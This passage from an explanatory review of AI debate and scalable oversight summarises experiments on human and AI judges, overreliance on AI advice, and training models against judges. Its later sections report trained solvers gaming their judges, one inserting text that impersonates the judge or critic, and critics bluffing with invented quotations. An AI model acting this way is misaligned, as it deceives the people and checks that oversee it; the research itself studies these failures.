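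The majority's gain of about 19 points is larger than that of the individual members, whose accuracy the debate raised by 13 points. If three people are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). This is about 43% for *p* = 0.45 and about 62% for *p* = 0.58. Majority voting therefore slightly lowers accuracy when members are right less than half the time, as they were before the debate, and slightly raises it when they are right more than half the time, as they were afterward.

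Voting helps less when the voters share a mistake. In the 36 groups where most members started with the false general picture, the majority was right 19% of the time before the debate and 42% afterwards. In the other 36 groups, the figures were 67% and 83%. A panel of the director's colleagues who all believed in the additive would probably resemble the first set.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one version, 127 people who had read a debate discussed it in chat rooms of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another version, 105 people each talked with two AI models that took opposite sides. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, and their confidence rose by five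 points. For someone arranging a briefing, these results favour collecting separate verdicts before people talk.

### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Both teams repeated their experiments with AI judges, which are cheaper and can assess thousands of debates. The researchers gave a model a mistaken view by writing it into the model's instructions. The two teams' results with AI judges differed from each other and from the results with people.

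In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, a debate often pushed AI judges further towards the belief they had been given. When Claude Sonnet 4 had the false picture, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 4% to 20%, while people with the false picture improved from 20% to 44%. When the models had no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not significant.

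Part of this contrast probably comes from the model's instructions, which were to answer authentically from the assigned perspective but also to revise its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps the false answer may be following the first instruction, whereas a person who keeps it believes it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. The correct facts were also probably in the models' training data, so the debate gave them less new information than it gave people.

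In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the researchers gave GPT-4o personas based on each human judge's age, background and COVID-19 beliefs. With these personas, GPT-4o was right up to 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. But the personas did not make it better at predicting what each person would decide. GPT-4o matched the human judge's verdict in 66% of debates with a persona and 68% without one.

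Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the assigned beliefs overrode the models' knowledge to different degrees. Whatever the reason, a model instructed to hold a belief is a poor substitute for a person who holds it, so results from such judges can't show whether a debate would correct the director.

### When people choose who argues

In both experiments, the researchers made sure that people saw both sides. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, gave participants more freedom. Forty people recruited at a university explored controversial questions, such as whether the United States should introduce a universal basic income. In one system, GPT-4 played several characters, perhaps an economist and an environmentalist, who argued in turn. Participants could choose, edit or remove them. The comparison system was a search engine that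 listed arguments for and against side by side. An eye tracker recorded how much attention participants gave to text that opposed their own view.

The first version of the paper concluded that the debates reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The team's fuller analysis did not support this. People gave opposing text 54% of their attention with the search engine and 52% with the debates, measured by reading time and adjusted for the number of characters on each side. Average changes of opinion were small and similar in both systems, and the median change was zero in each. These questions have no agreed right answer, so a change of opinion would not have counted as a correction.

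People picked fewer characters who disagreed with them than characters who agreed, by an average of almost one, which helps to explain the result. Those who picked more opponents also changed their opinions more, though this may only mean that open-minded people choose more opponents. The attention figures leave out sessions in which someone read only one side, so they understate how much people avoided disagreement.

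Shi and colleagues found one possible exception. People who scored high on a confirmation bias questionnaire paid less attention to opposing text overall, and the debates seemed to weaken this tendency. The effect was small and was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.085).

The comparison system already showed both sides, so the study tests what an argument between characters adds to a plain list of opposing points. It found no benefit, much as the AI-judge experiments described earlier found little benefit from rebuttals. The study also gives the director a practical reason to set the second model's instructions before she knows what it will argue. She is most likely to soften or skip the opposing case, if she can, when she already believes the finding.

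## Do arguments for and against stop people from following a wrong AI?

People often follow an AI's advice when it is wrong, and a supporting citation can make this worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had first answered correctly resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation and 35% of the time when it had one. Several decision aids are designed to reduce this overreliance by showing arguments for and against an answer side by side, usually without rebuttals.

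People can also avoid wrong advice by trusting all advice less. That would not help the battery director much, because she would reject sound findings along with faulty ones. A second case is useful to her if it makes her reject the finding more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

### Fact-checking with one explanation or two

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people judged whether claims were true. The claims came from a collection whose contributors had used Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other people. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true.

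Five groups of 16 people took part. One group saw only the claim. Three also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, an explanation in which GPT-3.5 gave its verdict, or both. The last group saw two GPT-3.5 explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, but not the model's own verdict.

That verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The last two columns split the claims by whether the verdict was right, even for people who never saw it.

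| What people saw | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

The two approximate figures are estimates that weight the other columns by 78% and 22%.

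Showing people explanations for both sides, rather than a single explanation, raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the single explanation was right. Both differences were statistically significant. Because 56% is only a little better than guessing, the second explanation mostly undid the harm of a misleading one without giving people a reliable way to find the right answer.

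Showing people explanations for both sides instead of one raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points when the model was wrong and lowered it by 14 when the model was right. These effects cancel if the model is right 60% of the time, since 0.4 × 21 and 0.6 × 14 both equal 8.4. GPT-3.5 was right more often than that, so people were probably less accurate on average with two explanations than with one. Someone who accepted every GPT-3.5 verdict would have scored 78%, at least as well as any group did.

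Much of the protection came from people following the model less overall, even when it was right. People who saw one explanation gave the model's answer 87% of the time when it was right and 65% when it was wrong, a gap of 22 points. People who saw both sides gave it 73% and 44% of the time, a gap of 29 points. The gap was 33 points for people who read the passages. In groups of 16, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

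People who saw explanations for both sides were not significantly more accurate than people who read the passages, whether the model's verdict was right or wrong. Reading the passages took longer, about two and a half minutes per claim compared with one minute for a single explanation. People who saw both explanations were also less confident than people who read the passages, but they were less confident in their right answers as well as their wrong ones, so they couldn't use their doubt to tell which answers to distrust.

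Si and colleagues asked people how they had decided. When people saw two explanations, 41.8% of the stated judgments rested on which side was more convincing. Some of them cited logic, while others reacted to tone, such as one who thought an explanation was "trying too hard". A judge who decides this way relies entirely on the correct side being more convincing.

For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The supporting explanation repeated this, while the opposing one correctly put him fifth. This narrowed the dispute to a single number, much as Irving and colleagues hoped a debate would, but readers had no passage where they could check it.

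In another 26.9% of the stated judgments, people noticed that both explanations supported the same answer. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote, as instructed, that a false claim about the only verified original sled from *Citizen Kane* was true, but then wrote that there was more than one sled. Such mistakes helped readers, but more capable models would probably make fewer of them, so this part of the benefit may shrink as models improve.

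### Evidence without a recommendation

When GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong, people who had only the passages were right 54% of the time, compared with 43% for people who also saw the model's explanation. A recommendation may influence people even when they have the evidence.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against each plausible answer instead of recommending one, and lets the person decide which answers to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes his example of a system for diagnosing skin cancer. The system rules out unlikely conditions, lists several plausible ones, and shows the clinician the evidence for and against each.

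Miller argues that people naturally reason by forming several hypotheses and testing them, but a recommendation makes them fixate on one answer, which they then accept or reject. He accepts that recommendations may still work best when people have to make large numbers of decisions. Weighing the evidence for every option takes more effort, so his approach is better suited to rare and important decisions like the director's.

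In evaluative AI, a single system provides the evidence on every side, whereas a debate has competing models that each argue for one side. The two ideas may be converging. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes using several models with different sources and styles of reasoning to deliberate about the options. It is a position paper and reports no experiment.

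Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the original idea with 302 people. Participants judged whether the price of each of twelve houses was low, medium or high, using six features such as the house's age and location. One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third group also didn't see the prediction, but could select any of the three prices to see the evidence about it.

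The evidence came from a formula. If *h* is a price class and *x* is a feature of the house, the weight of evidence is log(*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)). Suppose 60% of expensive houses are very well built, compared with 20% of other houses. Very good construction then has a weight of log(3), or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A feature that is less common among expensive houses than among other houses gets a negative weight.

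| What people saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Chose it when it was wrong | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82% | 74% | 0.290 |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 59% | 54% | 0.295 |
| Evidence about all three prices, prediction hidden | 76% | 53% | 0.267 |

Hiding the prediction appears to account for the whole drop in overreliance, because adding evidence about the other prices did not reduce overreliance further. The added evidence helped people reach the AI's answer when it was right. The gap between how often people followed right and wrong predictions grew from 8 points in the first group to 22 in the third, so the third group was not simply following the AI less.

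The researchers chose houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favours any aid that makes people doubt it. Hiding the recommendation also didn't fully hide the AI's opinion. When the classes are equally common, the model predicts the one with the highest total weight of evidence, so someone who added up the weights would get the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. For one expensive house, the evidence favoured a medium price, and Le and colleagues report that every participant chose medium.

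Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit among 375 people in Germany. The participants estimated the probability that each of four individuals had an income above the median. In the group whose setup followed Miller's proposal most closely, people had to click buttons to see the evidence for and against.

| | House-price experiment | Income experiment |
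|---|---|---|
| Information about each case | 6 features | 20 personal characteristics |
| Decisions per person | 12 | 4 |
| How often the AI was wrong | Half the time, by design | About a quarter of the time |
| How people got the evidence | Some on screen from the start; the group with evidence about all three prices selected which price to view | On request in one group, always on screen in two others |
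| Group without AI help | No | Yes |

The average Brier score was 0.230 for people who could request evidence, 0.200 for people without any AI help and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. None of the differences between groups was significant.

One possible reason is that some people made limited use of the evidence. Of the 91 people who had to request it, 57 (about 63%) looked at both sides every time. But this can't fully explain the result, since people who saw the evidence automatically scored 0.185, not clearly better than with no help.

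The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the income experiment, people who saw both the recommendation and the evidence scored 0.201, which was worse than people who saw only the evidence. The same was true for house prices, and the difference in each study was only about 0.02. With four decisions per person, Kornowicz's experiment would probably have missed an effect that small. Its AI was also wrong less often, so people had less to gain from doubting it.

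When Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, those without AI help mentioned 3.1 of the individual's characteristics on average, compared with 1.6 among those who could request evidence from the AI. The second group may have partly relied on the evidence the AI selected instead of examining the profile themselves, even though the AI made no recommendation. They may also have talked less about the profile because they had an AI to talk about.

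People seem to use evidence more when it is easy to access. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*, participants could open two source documents within the task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that about two-thirds of participants opened every document. Participants relied less on the AI's advice when they used the evidence, but they may have opened it because they already doubted the advice.

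A recommendation can also change how much evidence people require. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a proposed theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of them misleading. They measured sensitivity and threshold, two quantities from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*) and the threshold is −½(*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)), where *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* is the share of false themes they accept, and *Z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts 69% of real themes and 31% of false ones has a sensitivity of 1 and a threshold of 0. Someone who accepts 84% of real themes and 50% of false ones has the same sensitivity but a threshold of −0.5, so they accept themes on weaker evidence.

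Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ clearly between groups. Compared with people who had no AI help, a recommendation alone lowered the threshold by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. People who explored evidence without a recommendation had a threshold 0.09 lower, which could be due to chance. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw just a recommendation.

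The evidence that leaving out the recommendation limits the drop in people's threshold is fairly weak, because the 0.10 difference between a drop of 0.19 with it and 0.09 without it could also be due to chance. A lower threshold wasn't necessarily harmful, since unaided people were so cautious that they rejected many real themes. The group closest to the director's position, which saw a recommendation and could also explore alternative interpretations, still had a threshold 0.21 below that of the unaided group. The director already knows what the system found, so a second case can't return her to the position of someone who never heard a recommendation.

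### Both arguments when the AI's answer is available

Recchia and colleagues tested arguments for both options on people who could also ask the AI for its own answer. In their preliminary experiment, 192 participants each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered once alone, talked freely with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Before the conversation, half read an AI-written argument for each option. Everyone knew the model was usually but not always right.

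People were right 55% of the time at first. After the conversation, accuracy was 69% for those who had not read the arguments and 73% for those who had. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the AI's direct answer. Only the group that had not read the arguments scored significantly below the AI, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't establish that the arguments improved accuracy overall.

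The arguments made people less inclined to adopt the AI's answer. Based on the average shifts that Recchia and colleagues measured, someone who started out 50% sure of that answer would have ended about 83% sure without the arguments and 74% sure with them. People who had read both arguments were also more accurate when the AI was wrong and not clearly less accurate when it was right, which is more encouraging than the fact-checking result. However, this accuracy analysis was not planned in advance.

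However, people who saw arguments for and against had worse Brier scores, 0.376 compared with 0.329. People who confidently deferred to the AI scored well because the AI was right three times out of four. The arguments worsened scores by making people less sure of answers that were mostly correct, and the accuracy figures don't measure this loss of confidence.

GPT-3.5 was also a weak adviser, and its replies often revealed its errors. Each participant faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 people got that question right. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. A more consistent model would give people fewer such chances when it was wrong, though it might also write a stronger argument for the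 right side.

The AI's 75% accuracy does not measure GPT-3.5's ability, because the researchers picked the questions so that it would be right on exactly three of each person's four. Current models would probably answer more of these questions correctly, which would make always following the AI harder to beat. The experiment can't show how much a strong opposing argument would help on the questions they still got wrong.

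More time and outside sources did not solve the problem either. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers, three-quarters of which were correct, to 48 questions and asked them to research each one online for about 20 minutes. Half the participants also received an AI-written list of points to check. They scored 73%, while those without the list scored 74%. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

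### Advisers that agree or split

Unlike two advocates with assigned sides, advisers that choose their own answers sometimes agree, and people may then take their agreement as evidence. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied this with 348 people in an experiment conducted in Japanese. Participants made 50 predictions about people's incomes, reoffending or interest in a second date. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The AIs were simple decision trees, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

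Three advisers led to better decisions than one on two of the tasks. For income, average accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. For dating, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. There was no clear difference for reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

The next table shows how often people corrected a wrong answer and how often they made a harmful reversal. It covers panels of three, in cases where the person's first answer differed from the panel's majority.

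| Task | Corrections, unanimous panel | Corrections, split panel | Harmful reversals, unanimous panel | Harmful reversals, split panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

When one adviser on the panel dissented, people changed a right answer to a wrong one about half as often, but they also changed a wrong answer to a right one a third to a half less often. The dissent mainly made people follow the majority less, much as seeing both sides of a claim made people follow GPT-3.5 less. Even when the panel was split, people's final answers were still more accurate than their first ones.

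With five advisers, people's accuracy also improved when four agreed and one dissented. When the split was three to two, accuracy did not clearly improve on any task, and confidence fell on the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from conflicting advice. In a separate test, giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone did not measurably change accuracy.

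A three-to-two split among decision trees gives the person nearly balanced advice, as a two-sided briefing does. But the trees split because they reached different conclusions from the data, which may be a sign that the case is hard. The director's models disagree because she told them to, so their disagreement isn't evidence that the case is hard.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar limit in an experiment that split AI advice into parts that could conflict. The conditions changed how often people followed the advice, but there was no sign that they became better at telling right advice from wrong.

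## What sways the judge besides the merits of the case?

In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people who saw explanations for both sides often chose the one they found more convincing. The battery director can safely do the same only if the evidence is what convinces her. If length, tone or speaking order also affects her, a model can persuade her to accept a faulty finding without having the better evidence. Developers who train models on verdicts like hers would then reward whatever persuades judges, whether or not it is true.

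### Rewriting one side's case

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested how much presentation affects people's verdicts. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI advocate accused the culprit, and another accused an innocent suspect whom many of the story's readers had thought guilty. Each side presented some facts, made its case, and then answered the other. The advocates could interpret the facts but not invent any. The judges read the debate but not the story.

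In one story, a diamond necklace disappears at a party. The thief wore pointed heels that leave marks in carpet, while an innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets. One advocate could point to the marks and the other to the pockets.

The researchers then rewrote one side's case and rebuttal in one of four ways: making them longer, using more technical language, adding faulty reasoning, or referring repeatedly to the facts presented at the start. They rewrote the true side in half of these versions and the false side in the other half, so a preference for the rewritten side could not simply reflect the truth. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned an extra fifty cents for picking the culprit.

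| Version of the debate | Judges | Chose the first speaker's side |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side rewritten | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker's case rewritten | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker's case rewritten | 149 | 49.7% |

The last two rows differ by about 17 points. Half of that, 8.6 points, is the average shift towards whichever side the researchers had rewritten. The 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small. The interval treats every judgment as independent, although they all concern the same four stories. Other stories might give quite different results.

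In the first row, however, the first speaker did no better with a rewritten case than with the original, while rewriting the second speaker's case raised that side's share from 29% to 50%. Only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that rewriting helped both speakers equally.

None of the four kinds of rewriting had a statistically significant effect on its own. The estimated effects ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, with about 75 judges for each kind, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Lengthening the case had the largest estimated effect, but the longer cases also contained an extra supporting reason, so some judges may have responded to the content rather than the length.

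Liu and colleagues also screened the rewritten debates, keeping one only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and moved none away from it. An arbitrary change of style would therefore probably affect people less than these rewrites did. A model trained to win might find changes that affect people more, since it could try far more of them.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers rewrote one side's case but left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttal answered the original version. Liu and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can influence judgments even when an opponent can respond, but the opponents in their experiment could not respond to the rewritten rhetoric. An opponent who had read the faulty reasoning might have pointed it out, which is the main thing debate is supposed to achieve. The experiment shows that judges often fail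 to discount such changes on their own, but it did not test how much a capable opponent would help.

Judges had trouble noticing the changes. Only 30% correctly identified the rewritten side, and judges reported bias almost as often in debates that nobody had rewritten (49%) as in the others (55%). Those who identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the changes may have protected them, but judges answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

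Noticing which side had been rewritten didn't make people more accurate either. Those who noticed were right 52% of the time, and the rest were right 51% of the time. The rewritten side was telling the truth in half of the debates, so distrusting it led people away from the culprit about as often as towards them. If the director marks down a case because it sounds slick, she risks the same mistake.

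Neither confidence nor experience protected judges from error. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Those who were very familiar with detective puzzles were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who weren't, though that gap was barely significant. Familiarity with the particular kind of rewriting made no difference.

### Did speaking order matter, or were some stories easier?

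Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was larger in the unaltered debates, at 75% compared with 32%. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but the same side spoke first in every version of a given story, so differences between the stories could also explain it.

The next table uses the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

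| Story | Who spoke first | Judges who were right |
|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | The correct side | 72% |
| The Diamond Necklace | The correct side | 66% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | The wrong side | 51% |
| The Missing Briefcase | The wrong side | 29% |

The correct side spoke first in two of the four stories, and judges found those two the easiest. Speaking first may have helped those advocates, or the clues in those stories may have been clearer. Liu and colleagues argue that the two-two split balanced the order. That balance keeps speaking order from distorting the 8.6-point result, a comparison between versions of the same stories. To measure the effect of order itself, they would have had to show the same debate in both orders.

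The six AI judges did not share the apparent preference for the first speaker. In the unaltered debates, they chose that side in only 9 of 24 verdicts. AI judges may respond to order differently from people, so this doesn't establish whether speaking first helps with human judges, but it is a reason not to assume that it does.

Earlier work had found that taking turns can instead favour the second speaker, who can answer an argument the first has just made and often has the last word. Carro and colleagues therefore had both advocates write each turn at the same time, and also produced every debate with the positions swapped. Writing at the same time removes this advantage, but the judge may still be swayed by which case they read first. The director can read the two cases for the first time only once, so the simplest check is to give a colleague the same cases in the opposite order.

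The story problem also affects what seems to be the study's most useful advice, which is to rely on physical evidence. Of the 56 judges who based their verdict on physical evidence, 77% were right, compared with 46% of the others, but 53 of the 56 had read one of the two easier stories. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with only 4 of the 16 who didn't, because the marks in the carpet were the decisive clue. In the quarterback story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Across all the stories, judges who cited physical evidence still chose the rewritten side 69% of the time.

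### When persuasion helps the truth

Khan and colleagues found that selecting more persuasive arguments on both sides made debate judges more accurate. That seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' result, but the two teams changed different things.

Khan and colleagues selected whole arguments from 16 drafts. A draft could win because it was better written or because it quoted a more telling passage, and the advocate for the true answer usually had better passages to quote. Liu and colleagues kept the evidence nearly the same and changed how one side presented it. They applied the changes equally often to the true and false answers, so any effect of equal size on both would cancel out in the average accuracy.

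A simple model shows how both results can hold. Let *t* be the advantage that the evidence gives the true side, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ the advantages that presentation gives the true and false sides. The true side wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(*t* + *s*₁ − *s*₂)). If the true side would win 80% of verdicts on the evidence alone, *t* is about 1.39. Liu and colleagues' estimate for one rewritten case is about 0.37 on this scale.

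| Who uses the more effective presentation | Share of verdicts for the true side |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 80% |
| Both sides | 80% |
| Only the false side | 73% |
| Only the true side | 85% |

These figures are based on the assumptions that the estimate applies to debates with a clearer answer and that presentation helps both sides equally. Neither experiment tested either assumption. In Liu and colleagues' debates, *t* was close to zero on average, since judges were right only about half the time even when nobody had rewritten anything. Presentation can affect the verdict most when the evidence leaves judges guessing.

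On this account, selecting for persuasiveness helps as long as it mainly increases *t*, for instance by making both sides look harder for evidence. It does harm when the easiest way to win is a style that sways judges and helps the false side more. Khan and colleagues found that selecting from 16 drafts helped, but a training run involves a much longer search for whatever wins.

### Training a model to win

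Without an opponent, a model trained to persuade a judge often becomes more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models as solvers of school mathematics problems, with other AI models as judges. A solver earned more reward the more strongly the judge believed its answer was correct. In one pairing, the judge accepted 69% of the solver's answers to unseen problems at the start and 90% after 150 training steps, while the share of answers that were correct went from 61% to 59%.

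Average accuracy never rose by more than four points in Wang's twelve pairings. When Wang instead rewarded the larger of the two solvers for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy rose by about five points, so the judge had been limiting that solver's improvement. The smaller solver gained little from either reward. Solvers generally fooled a judge less if it started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

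One accepted solution correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then adds these up to 31 instead of 41. The judge missed this error even though it was a much larger model than the solver. An opponent should be most useful for catching this kind of error, because it only has to point to the last line.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested the effect of adding a critic. The team had a Claude model write fifty solutions to each problem and fifty critiques of each solution, and a weaker AI judge scored every pair. They then picked the best-scoring solution from batches of up to twenty, which imitates a modest amount of training. On ten programming problems, this selection raised the solutions' win rate but lowered their accuracy when the judge saw no critique, whereas it raised accuracy when the judge also saw one.

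Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from also selecting the most effective critiques. An ordinary model told to criticise did about as well as an optimised critic. The main analysis covered only 28 problems, and the results varied by subject. Adding a round in which the solver answered the critic raised accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

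Kenton and colleagues applied much more pressure in August 2026, in the experiment that trained one Google DeepMind model as both solver and critic. When they trained the solver alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to insert commentary that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such text. Meanwhile, the judge's own written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

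With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the solver trained alone and 77.3% for a solver rewarded according to the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between those two solvers, though that is only two percentage points. The researchers consider it more important that accuracy held up, because on real tasks nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training then.

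In preliminary runs, critics that didn't train alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. This seems to contradict Arcadia Alignment's finding that an untrained critic is enough. A likely explanation is that thousands of training steps give a solver many more chances to exploit a fixed critic's weaknesses than picking the best of twenty answers does.

When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques, the critic learned to write longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but it may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues expect a critic to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it.

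The main set of instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. Despite these instructions, the critic went from conceding often early in training to conceding rarely by the end, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. A different set of instructions, which asked for the strongest evidence against every solution, led to the same behaviour.

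In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached with a single critique. The earlier experiments found little benefit from rebuttals, but rebuttals matter more when the critic makes things up and the judge is too weak to notice. The director may be in the weak judge's position when the argument depends on statistics.

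In another experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to set the critic's reward but didn't show them to the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it was rewarded for assessing them correctly, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or changed its verdict too rarely. So a model that can recognise a wrong solution may still have trouble getting a judge to reject it.

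A critic that is useful in training may be a bad choice for a briefing. After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, and accept that it may lie as long as the solver ends up correct. If the director used this critic as her second model, she would be reading arguments from the part of the system that nobody had tried to make honest, and the critic would attack a sound finding about as hard as a faulty one.

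Training can also make the debate more informative, as it did in the story task that Arnesen and colleagues used. They note that an earlier attempt at such training, by Radhakrishnan in 2023, did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

All of these experiments used AI judges, but people also have weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit during training. Kenton and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wen and colleagues, which found that ordinary training on human feedback can lead models to write convincing but factually flawed answers. It is still unknown whether an opponent would reduce that problem as much for human judges as it did for an AI judge.

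### Errors that judges share

Training on human verdicts rewards a model most for exploiting mistakes that people make consistently. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an argument about this by Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the original debate proposal. Pooling verdicts can correct one person's mistake, but it helps much less when most people share the mistake, for example if chemists in general underestimate how much a new production line can change the results.

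Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. He then lets the critic choose any set of questions up to that share and replace the judge's answers to them with any others. The other advocate wins only if its argument still holds. If the advocates have unlimited ability, the winning arguments are exactly those that hold despite errors on any such set.

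Suppose the case for the battery finding rests entirely on the director's judgment that the cells from the old and new lines are comparable. The critic can defeat the case by overriding that one judgment. If three separate pieces of evidence each support the finding, the critic has to override her judgment on all three. The rule therefore favours conclusions that don't depend on a single fallible judgment.

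The difficulty is deciding which questions to count in ε, the share that people answer wrongly. People might be wrong on only 2% of the questions they normally face, but trained advocates could steer every debate towards that 2%. Irving points out that the questions at the end of a debate may look nothing like everyday ones. Researchers can observe which questions the trained advocates produce, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

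Readers of the post raised two further objections. First, any one decision involves only a tiny fraction of the questions people could be asked, so the critic might be able to override every answer that bears on it, and even a well-supported finding would then lose. Second, it is unclear how anyone could measure ε on questions whose correct answers nobody knows. One suggestion in reply was to have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of these questions. Another, described in the reply as not ideal, was to raise ε until the method stops accepting useful work and then lower it a little.

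*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar idea more practical by letting the critic win by showing that the other side's case is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose everyone accepts that a majority of sound studies settles whether a claim is true, and an advocate says that 66 of 99 published studies support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 of the studies can support it, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a false statement.

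If the advocate says instead that exactly 50 of the 99 agree, a single error would overturn the conclusion, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the critic can win by objecting to such a case without finding the error, so the advocate must present a case with some room for error. The director could object in the same way if reclassifying one batch of cells would change the defending model's conclusion.

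The critic avoids more searching when each statement rests on further statements. If each statement has 99 parts and there are three levels, a full search would cover 970,299 parts at the bottom level. If the critic has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing a false part at each level, each attempt has at least a 1-in-64 chance of reaching a false statement at the bottom. It can repeat the process until it has very probably exposed the error.

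This protects the judge against an advocate's false statements but not against her own mistakes, because Li and colleagues assume she answers the final small question correctly. They also prove that no method that uses only people's answers, and assumes nothing about how they reach them, can solve problems of this kind in substantially fewer steps. To do better, researchers would have to use knowledge of how people judge, including which kinds of question they tend to get wrong.

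## What if both sides miss the same flaw, or one side has no case?

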